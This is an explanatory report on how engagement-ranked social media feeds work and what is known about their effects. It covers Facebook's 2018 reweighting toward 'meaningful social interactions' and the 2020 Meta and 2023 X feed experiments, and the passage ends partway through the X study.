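# What engagement-optimised recommender systems do to whole populations of users, and how much of it is known

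## How engagement ranking works and what it would take to know its effects

A recommender system, or ranker, is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed soon after. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s. Until 2016, Twitter showed users the posts written or shared by accounts they followed, newest first, which is usually called a chronological feed. That year Twitter began to rank the feed, and ByteDance launched TikTok, where the accounts a user follows have little effect on what appears. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tells this history in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and finds that the big platforms' rankers are far more alike than different. Nearly all of them order posts by how likely the user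 is to engage with them.

Engagement here means any action the platform can record as it happens, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or a minute of viewing. It is a proxy that doesn't directly measure what the company, its users or society might want. The company wants users who keep coming back and see advertisements, users presumably want something worth their time, and a society may want citizens who know what is going on and tolerate one another.

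### From thousands of posts to one feed

Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take far too long, so a feed first makes a rough selection, which engineers call candidate generation. In Narayanan's general account, this leaves a few hundred posts. On X (formerly Twitter), it leaves a few thousand, of which 35 reach the screen, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), an unofficial walk-through of the code that X released that August. According to X's own notes, the candidates come from the accounts a user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts.

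A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. The estimate starts from the rate at which people who have behaved like this user liked or ignored similar posts. The model learns from enormous amounts of past behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

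Last comes the score. Write pᵢ for the predicted probability that the user takes action i, and wᵢ for the weight the company attaches to that action. The score of a post for that user is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ

and the feed runs in roughly descending order of S. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights.

Two invented posts show how much the ranking depends on those weights. Post A, a picture of a friend's dog, has a 0.10 chance of a like from this user and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B, a provocative remark about a local election, has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment. The last row of the table uses the weights for likes and replies in X's August 2026 code, as listed in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026).

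| Weight on a like | Weight on a comment | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | A |
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.79 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | B |

The order flips as soon as a comment counts for more than one and a half likes. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in every row. (The weights Facebook chose in 2018 are the next section's subject.)

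Each weight in X's ranking code multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not a count of what other people have done. The code weights a report at −234 and a like at 0.5, which led to the mistaken claim that one user's report of a post cancels 468 likes. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, a large weight also partly makes up for the rarity of the action.

Real feeds depart from the simple sum. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, while posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. YouTube has ranked mainly by expected watch time since 2012. Companies also keep changing their rankers. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, lists four changes between August and December 2026 to the weight on a predicted "not interested", from −43.2 to −55.72. A researcher who began studying X's ranker in August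 would have been studying a somewhat different one by December.

### Why companies rank by engagement

The best argument for ranking by engagement is that engagement data is plentiful and arrives quickly. A platform may care about revenue, contented users, or even civic life, but Narayanan points out that nobody has a good way to connect any of those to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Nobody can predict whether a video shown tonight will make someone close their account next spring, but the platform can tell within seconds whether that person watches it, and it gets the same feedback on every other post in the feed.

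Engagement ranking also seems to work on the companies' terms. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that executives care less about engagement than about retention, meaning whether people still use the service months later. The paper was written for the Integrity Institute, an association of people who have worked on platform safety. It reports that in experiments against chronological feeds, engagement ranking typically raises the number of daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99%. The increases are larger when the effects of users on one another are included. Cunningham has industry experience but supports these broad ranges with only a few examples. Still, the direction is hard to doubt, because people would not return in greater numbers to a feed full of things that don't interest them.

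Users may keep returning to a platform without benefiting from it, as smokers return to cigarettes. But survey answers do not straightforwardly contradict click data. Cunningham reports that when companies asked users about material the companies considered offensive or hyper-partisan, the answers were often more favourable than the companies had hoped.

Engagement ranking relies on quick reactions, which can miss much of an item's value. Cunningham observes that if shoppers had to choose apples by sight alone, shops would fill with good-looking apples that have little taste. This hardly matters for a joke or a photograph, where the first impression is most of the value, but it matters a good deal for a factual claim. Suppose honest publishers run the most clickable true headlines they can find, while dishonest publishers run the most clickable ones they can invent. False headlines will then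 be overrepresented at the top of a ranking by clicks, even though no one designed it to favour them. Readers learn to be somewhat suspicious of exciting headlines, but the pattern persists because they can't perfectly separate the true from the false.

Leaked Facebook research from 2019 fits this account, as it found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement than good ones. Cunningham adds a caution that applies to many such findings. If a ranker already penalises low quality, a poor post reaches the feed only when its predicted engagement is high. Quality and engagement will then be negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all the posts the ranker could have shown.

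Companies can respond by choosing better behavioural signals. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2012 lowered clicks at first and raised retention later. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) develop a theory in which a signal deserves more weight when it tracks what users value, when producers find it hard to manipulate, and, for users at least, when the model can predict it with little error. When they applied the theory to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, the weights that were best for users also reduced misinformation and raised the quality of the sites, though they had not optimised for either. They did not test the weights on users, so the result only covers which posts would rank higher or lower. It does suggest that "engagement" includes both good and bad proxies for what users value, and that some of the harm attributed to ranking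 by behaviour may come from poor weights.

All of this assumes a ranker that scores the user's next response. A system can also be trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks, which raises separate worries discussed in a later section.

### What an A/B test measures

Knowing a platform's engagement formula is not enough to know its effects. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the release as welcome but limited. How much a higher score increases a post's reach depends on how users react to the post and how those reactions then change its ranking. Only Twitter could know the size of this effect, and only if it had tested it.

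Companies test changes to a ranker with an A/B test, a randomised trial like those used for drugs. The company randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which gets the new ranker, or a control group, which keeps the old one. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect of the change. The test usually lasts a few weeks. To measure slower effects, some companies also keep a holdout, a group of users who stay off a system for a long time. Cunningham notes that Twitter has kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed as a holdout since 2016.

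What a company wants from the test is the effect of giving the new ranker to everybody. Researchers at Facebook, Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, write it as

τ = μ(1) − μ(0)

where μ(1) is the average outcome when every user has the treatment and μ(0) the average when no user has it. This is the population-level effect. An ordinary A/B test never observes either term. It compares treated and untreated people who live in the same mixed world, and the comparison equals τ only if each person's outcome depends on that person's own assignment and on nobody else's. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. When it fails, there is interference, or spillover.

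### Content, person, population

People arguing about feeds often conflate three questions that need different evidence: what content the ranker promotes, how having the ranker affects one user, and how it affects a population in which everyone has it.

Researchers have often used automated accounts to study what platforms promote. They set a program to watch partisan videos, or videos about unhealthy weight loss, and record what the platform offers next, which tends to be more of the same. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, accept these findings but point out that programs stick to one kind of content more rigidly than people do, so the studies can overstate how extreme a real person's feed becomes. More important, the studies record only what the platform shows, so they can't establish whether a feed full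 of angry politics makes its reader any angrier.

To learn how a feed affects people, researchers have to survey them or track their later behaviour, and compare people who differ only in their feed. Stray and colleagues find that experiments on media of all kinds mostly show small average effects on what people think. They also find that no one has used the same measures to trace the whole loop, from what people engage with, to what the ranker shows them, to what they come to believe, and back to what they engage with. There is evidence for each link, but it comes from different studies of different things.

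Engagement ranking can affect people by routes other than their own feeds. Narayanan cites research in which American politicians learned to be less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. Those politicians also govern citizens who have never opened the app. An experiment that switched one voter's feed to chronological order would miss this effect, because the politicians would still be writing for everyone else's feed. Stray and colleagues criticise studies that draw conclusions about democracy from effects on individuals. This inference is unsafe whether or not a study finds harm, because a null result for individuals is weak evidence that society is unaffected, and a harmful effect may shrink or grow as everybody adapts.

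### When one person's feed affects another

A sound experiment can mislead badly, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that using a recommender system raises a person's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of how much people vary), perhaps because it is fun. Suppose also that everyone else's use lowers that person's wellbeing by 0.15 SD, because friends go out less or public debate turns nastier.

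A small test before launch compares a few users, at +0.05 SD, with non-users, at about zero, and gives an effect of +0.05 SD. After the company launches the system, everyone gains 0.05 SD and loses 0.15 SD, so the population is 0.10 SD worse off than if the system did not exist.

A holdout after launch does not reveal the mistake, because everybody else's use still harms the few people who stay off the system. They are at about −0.15 and users are at −0.10, so users again appear better off by 0.05. If the harm grows in proportion to the share p of people who use the system, users are at 0.05 − 0.15p and non-users at −0.15p, and the difference is 0.05 whatever p is. The average over the whole population is −0.10p, which falls steadily as the system spreads. When almost everyone uses the system, a person who quits alone loses 0.05, even though everyone would be better off if nobody used it.

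Similar interference occurs in ordinary product tests. Karrer and colleagues describe a two-week trial of a new reply button for Facebook Stories, the short-lived posts that people share with friends. The button cut emoji replies from viewers by about 24% and raised text replies by about 11%. The usual test could barely detect the effect on the people who posted the stories, because each poster heard from viewers in both groups. It estimated a change of −0.05% in the share of posters who received any feedback. The team then randomised clusters of users who interacted with one another, so that a poster and more of that poster's audience got the same version. The estimate became −0.91%, about eighteen times as large, even though the clusters captured only around 40% of the interactions.

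Interference can also make a test overstate an effect. When Facebook gave more prominence to job advertisements that had few applicants, a test that randomised individual users found 71.8% more applications to jobs that had none. Randomising by local commuting area put the increase at 49.7%. In the first test, treated users had been getting to the neglected jobs first, which left fewer for the control group. Karrer and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations and expect that many changes to the site involve too little interference to matter. They also suspect that experimenters usually ignore interference for convenience, not because they have checked that it is small. Interference is a problem at LinkedIn too, where standard randomisation can give highly biased results when connected users influence each other, according to *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*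 (2019).

The two rankers in a test can also affect each other without any contact between users, because both usually learn from the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, examined a trial on a large commercial system that promoted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher where viewing habits overlapped more with those of the countries that had it. The old ranker had apparently learned from data generated by the new one.

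This can even reverse a result, as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves for simplified learning systems. A ranker that never tries unfamiliar items will settle on mediocre ones and, when used alone, fall further and further behind a rival that explores more. In a shared test, it learns from the rival's experiments without its own results suffering from the failed ones, so it comes out ahead and the company deploys the worse ranker. The paper suggests giving the apparent winner a growing share of the traffic and checking whether overall performance drops. This check would also detect the problem in the wellbeing example above, where the average falls as p rises, but only if someone were measuring wellbeing.

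Randomising clusters or countries helps as long as the spillover stays inside them, but it makes the estimates less precise. In the jobs trial, the margin of error rose from 5 percentage points to 18. Some effects can't be isolated this way at all. A national election has a single electorate, and there is no otherwise identical country with different feeds to compare it with.

### Why a small average can matter

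Most effects that researchers find for feeds are small, but a shift of 0.05 SD that makes almost no difference to one person can matter across a billion people. Suppose that anxiety scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and that clinicians worry about anyone more than 2 SD above the mean, which is about 2.28% of people. If everyone's score rose by 0.05 SD, that share would grow by an eighth to 2.56%, an increase of about 2.8 million people per billion, although hardly anyone would notice a change in themselves. This example too is hypothetical, and a ranker that lowered anxiety by the same amount would move a similar number of people below the threshold.

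The calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally, which is unlikely. Stray and colleagues suggest that a small average may conceal large effects on a few people. A study would also find an average of 0.05 SD if one person in twenty, picked at random, moved by a full SD and the other nineteen did not move. The share beyond the line would then rise to about 2.95%, or 6.8 million more people per billion, which is far worse than if everyone shifted equally. The increase would be larger still if the people who moved were already near the line.

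They also suggest that effects build up over time. A single post rarely changes anyone's mind, but seeing the same theme every day for years might. A six-week trial could not show whether a change of 0.05 SD would stay that size or grow.

Effects of this size also require large samples. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD requires about 6,300 people in each group, even if everyone answers the survey and no participant affects another. A platform can easily find that many users, but an outside team has to recruit and pay them, and it will need more if the treatment has to go to whole clusters of friends.

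## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed what its News Feed was built to maximise, saying this was for its users' good. Outsiders know an unusual amount about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021. Most of the details below come from two news reports based on those documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) in the Wall Street Journal and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) from CNN.

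### Why Facebook changed the objective

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", which the company shortened to MSI (Fortune, 2018). The feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. In April 2018, the head of News Feed described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

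The company's second reason, which it publicised less, was a fear that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's teams never fully worked out why, though they came to suspect that video and other professional content was part of the cause. In an internal training video, one employee gave both reasons, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

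The motives are compatible, but they require different measurements. Facebook could find out whether the change had stopped the decline in commenting just by counting comments, but it would have had to ask people how they were doing over time to find out whether the change improved their well-being.

### How Facebook chose the weights

The team had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz recounts that the team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the resharer and that person's friends.

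The team also predicted how many new posts people would write in response to likes and comments, using experiments in which some posts received slightly more of them than usual. The weights therefore partly reflected how much an interaction encouraged people to keep posting, which may be quite different from how much it meant to them. The scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
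|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different points for event replies.)

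Facebook used the points to measure its success, and it used the same weights to rank posts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan reconstructs the ranking formula as the weighted sum from the previous section with an adjustment for closeness:

S = a(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

Here a is larger when the user is closer to the person posting. If users engaged more with their friends, the model would learn that without the adjustment, so Narayanan reads it as a deliberate attempt to favour friends even if that reduced immediate engagement.

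The two invented posts from the previous section show how weak that protection could be. If every comment is long enough to earn 30 points, the picture of the dog scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 and the provocative remark about the election scores 0.04 + 1.50 = 1.54. If the picture comes from a friend (a = 1) and the remark from a stranger (a = 0.3), the remark still scores higher, by 0.46 to 0.40. The survey respondents had said that the person mattered more than the type of interaction, but a weight of 30 on comments can reverse that.

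Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document describing the surveys doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A furious reply and a kind one of the same length earned the same points. All emoji reactions also still had equal weight in December 2019, although an employee noted that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

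Facebook told CNN that it had run three tests on a subset of users before the launch. It also said the switch was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted towards ranking.

### What staff, publishers and parties reported

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked for a while. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but a 2019 research note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. The results also varied by country. In India, the new metric was reducing daily use on Android phones by April 2018, and by September Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries.

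Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Over the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46% compared with the previous six months. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material now spread furthest. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", a post that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Videos about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

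BuzzFeed had an interest in getting its traffic back. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would take advantage of this.

Political parties gave the most specific account of changing what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%, according to an internal report by Facebook researchers in April 2019. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but used what worked. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Hagey and Horwitz report that some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

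Others in politics had the opposite complaint. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, thought talk of a "healthy" feed was an excuse to show people fewer conservative videos.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported in the Washington Post that Facebook had given the angry-face emoji five times the weight of a like. An outside report from 2019, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), had already found that the angry reaction dominated many pages after the change, along with articles on abortion, religion and guns. According to the magazine Reason, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

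The angry emoji probably gets more blame than it deserves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that every reaction except the like had the same weight, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The five-point rule must therefore have lifted many more posts that drew "love" than posts that drew "angry". Reason magazine adds that anger is sometimes the right response, such as to a video of police abuse. But neither objection applies to comments. One long comment was worth six angry reactions, and arguments produce many long comments.

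### The corrections Facebook made and refused

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Later proposals targeted a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further down the chain.

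In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. According to Stepanov's notes, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her team had proposed the change because they doubted that MSI measured something good for users, which is the assumption that would justify Zuckerberg's condition.

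Facebook did make other corrections. In 2020 it cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 points. It had already cut the angry-face reaction to the same weight, and that autumn it planned to reduce it to zero and to stop counting deleted and one-character comments. According to the angry-face proposal, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Comments kept their high weight, so Narayanan suspects that the cut to reshares also backfired, by giving posts that start arguments an even greater advantage. No leaked document confirms this. In early 2021 Facebook also trained a model on survey answers to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one.

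Lost engagement was one obstacle, and the fear of being seen to judge content was another. Cunningham writes that companies especially fear being seen to judge political content, and that in 2020 News Feed engineers were told to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality". Adjusting the weight on a reshare was easier than saying which posts were bad. Facebook did single out politics in August 2021, when it announced wider tests of a feed that relied less on whether a user was likely to comment on or share a political post.

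Meta, as the company has been called since late 2021, still appears to use the language of 2018. According to PJ Media's *The Feed Is the Lie* (2026), a hostile opinion column, its stated aim is to show users posts they will find meaningful. In *A Comparative Survey Of Algorithmic Feed Recommendation System Designs*, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy describe the purpose of social media feeds in general as maximising usage. Both descriptions can be true if the company infers what users find meaningful from how they use the platform, as it did in 2018. Narayanan found few leaked documents on Facebook's weights from after the first half of 2020.

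### How strong the evidence is

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some of them had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with such attempts. In October 2021 Zuckerberg told investors that critics were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company.

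The objection about selection is fair, since Haugen chose what to copy, journalists chose what to print, and many of the memos came from staff whose job was to look for problems. But only Meta can supply the missing evidence. Stone is right about the long-standing trend in partisanship, but was answering a stronger claim than Facebook's researchers had made. They had written that the formula was encouraging publishers and parties to post worse material, and the trend is not evidence for or against that.

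Some of the internal findings are weaker than they look. The finding that angry posts contained more misinformation is a correlation, and the filtering problem described in the previous section could distort it. The parties were estimating their own behaviour, and a party that has turned nasty has a strong motive to blame an algorithm. The timing is also uncertain. One security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43%, but it counted over the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of autumn 2017. Those clashes began before the new ranking and would have made people angry anyway.

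Still, publishers and parties in several countries told Facebook much the same thing, and their account fits the published weights. There is also a little experimental evidence from a 2018 test, described by Cunningham, in which Facebook gave some users a feed with much less ranking. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on the site and seeing 15% fewer political posts. This suggests that Facebook's ranking at the time was adding politics to people's feeds, although the 2020 experiments in the next section found the reverse.

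All of this evidence concerns what the feed rewarded, what people posted and what users saw. It makes a good case that a proxy chosen partly for users' benefit gave publishers and parties a reason to be more divisive. None of it measures whether users became angrier, more hostile to the other side or less happy, so it can't settle whether the change did what Zuckerberg promised for their well-being. (Meta's own research on well-being comes up in a later section, on the court cases.)

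### The effect on what people post

A change in what parties post can affect people whichever feed they use. Clementson (2026) argues that debates about feeds keep missing this, in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review). Clementson describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages reach more people than others, the people who post learn which ones do, and the information available to everybody gradually changes.

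The argument is meant to explain how experiments on individuals can give mixed results even if the wider system is seriously harmed. Clementson begins with two such experiments, one on Facebook and Instagram that found no measurable change in several political attitudes and one on X that found some. Both test whether a feed changes the person reading it. They would miss a change in what politicians write for everyone, for the reason given in the previous section. If a party has made 80% of its posts negative, its followers get negative posts whichever feed the experiment gives them.

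Clementson's article is a commentary, and the two experiments don't measure supply, so the argument needs support from elsewhere. Some exists for the claim that posters learn. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, review evidence that likes teach ordinary users to share attention-grabbing material even when it is inaccurate, and that this can become a habit. Parties and publishers with staff watching the numbers presumably learn faster, and publishers who refuse to adapt may lose their audience. (Formal models of creators competing for reach come later.)

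The Facebook documents come closer to showing the whole process. They record a known change in the weights, followed by reports from posters that they had changed their output because of it. But Narayanan notes that Fox News had been posting divisive material to attract comments long before the change, so the new formula can't have created the tactic. To find out how much the formula increased divisive posting, researchers would need to code the tone of many parties' posts before and after January 2018 and compare them with the same parties' posts on platforms that had not changed their ranking.

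## Switching the algorithm off and on: Facebook and Instagram in 2020, X in 2023

Facebook's leaked documents could not show whether its feed made readers more hostile to political opponents. The largest attempt to find out came during the 2020 US presidential election, when Facebook let 17 outside academics design experiments on its users. According to the research team's own summary, the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the company could refuse a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

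### Facebook and Instagram in chronological order

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The other participants kept the ranked feed. The platforms had put invitations to the study at the top of people's feeds in August. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Participants shared records of their activity on the platform and answered up to five surveys.

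People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. The volunteers were already keen users. Those who kept the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the site than the average American who used it at least monthly, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Some of the time they would have spent there went to other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube, which also rank content by engagement.

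The chronological feed also changed what people saw, and the next table lists these changes in relative terms. On Facebook, for example, content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%.

| Kind of content | Share of Facebook feed | Change when chronological | Share of Instagram feed | Change when chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
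| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

On Facebook, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences replaced them. Overall, users saw more politics and more content from dubious sources, but less abuse and less content from like-minded sources. If these changes push attitudes in different directions, their effects could partly cancel out.

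In Facebook's 2018 test, reducing ranking had led to fewer political posts in people's feeds, not more. But Facebook weakened one of the ranking formula's boosts for civic posts in spring 2020, so the two tests probably compared chronological order with rather different ranking systems.

Guess and colleagues still found no significant change in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They also found no significant change in issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The margin of error for affective polarisation was about 0.03 standard deviations either way.

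### What the null result rules out

A margin that narrow rules out a quick, sizeable effect, so a chronological feed did not calm partisans by 0.1 SD within a few months. Jennifer Pan, one of the study's leaders, called such a feed "no silver bullet".

A slow effect is another matter. Affective polarisation among Americans rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, which comes to 0.003 SD in an average six weeks. Six weeks is also roughly how long participants had had the new feed when they answered the average survey. Even if chronological order had thrown the national trend into reverse at full speed, the change would have been a tenth of the margin of error. (The trend began decades before Facebook did, so the feed can't account for all of it.)

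The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had not changed. They suggested that three months may have been too short, that people had already used these platforms for years, or that Facebook and Instagram are only two of many sources of information. Iyer lists another explanation from the researchers, that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. The experiment also did not change the incentives of everyone who posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes this as a missing "general equilibrium" effect.

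Three companion experiments kept the ranking algorithm but removed particular kinds of content from the feed. One removed all reshared posts. Participants saw less than half as much political news and 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation did not change and they knew less about the news. Andrew Guess explained that reshares include some misleading material but even more from trustworthy sources. Only 1.3% of the 14.6 million people who saw the invitation to this study agreed to take part, so the volunteers may not have been typical, though the researchers weighted the results to reflect Facebook's wider population.

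Another experiment tested the echo chamber idea by cutting posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, these users saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other political side, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures.

In the most recent result, from *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), removing about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation also had no measurable effect on attitudes. But most people saw little of this content to begin with, and a small minority saw most of it, so the average over all participants would barely change even if the attitudes of the few heavy readers did.

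Together, these experiments make it unlikely that any one of these features was quickly changing the average user's attitudes in late 2020. Minds were hard to change then, because most Americans already had strong views on the election.

### The emergency measures

While the experiment was running, Facebook was changing the ranked feed that served as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company had made 63 "break-glass" changes, temporary measures against election misinformation and inflammatory posts. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

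A leaked memo, written for the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021, revealed what about a dozen of these measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), whose author helped to write the memo, describes several. One reduced a post's reach in proportion to the software's estimate of the probability that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 40% likely to break the rules lost 40% of its distribution. Facebook dropped that measure in early December. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud until 30 November. Others demoted news publishers with low quality ratings. The ranked feed therefore changed more than once during the experiment.

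Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day, 3 November, and stayed low until March. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which the table shows as a 68.8% increase from ranked to chronological. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of that gap.

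As a rough estimate, if the measures had cut the untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have contained 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, a gap of 22% instead of 41%. If the cut applied only from election day, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the gap would have been nearer 32%. On either figure, the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. However, the calculation treats two different measures as the same, since Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to poorly rated news sites and Guess and colleagues counted posts from repeat offenders. It also assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed.

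Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results, and replied that they had always presented the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had warned in the paper that a different ranker might have produced different results. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't show what Facebook's feed does in an ordinary month. The measures may have made the ranked feed unusually calm. If so, the experiment compared chronological order with a milder feed than the one Facebook's staff had worried about in 2018 and 2019, and the null result for polarisation is weaker evidence about that earlier feed.

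The dispute also raised the question of who controls such research. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Facebook did not have to register changes to its ranking algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could adjust its algorithm to look better. They offer no evidence that Facebook did so here, and the election was reason enough for the measures. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* goes further, calling the episode an example of industry control over academic work. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, thought the studies were rigorous and ethical but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

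### X in 2023: switching on as well as off

Everyone in the Meta experiment began with the ranked feed, so the study could test only the effect of losing it. An experiment on X also tested the effect of gaining one. By 2023 X let each user choose between a ranked feed, under the tab "For you", and a chronological one, under "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run their experiment without help from X (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

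The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they already used. Of these users, 76% used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. The final sample was the 4,965 people who completed a second survey.

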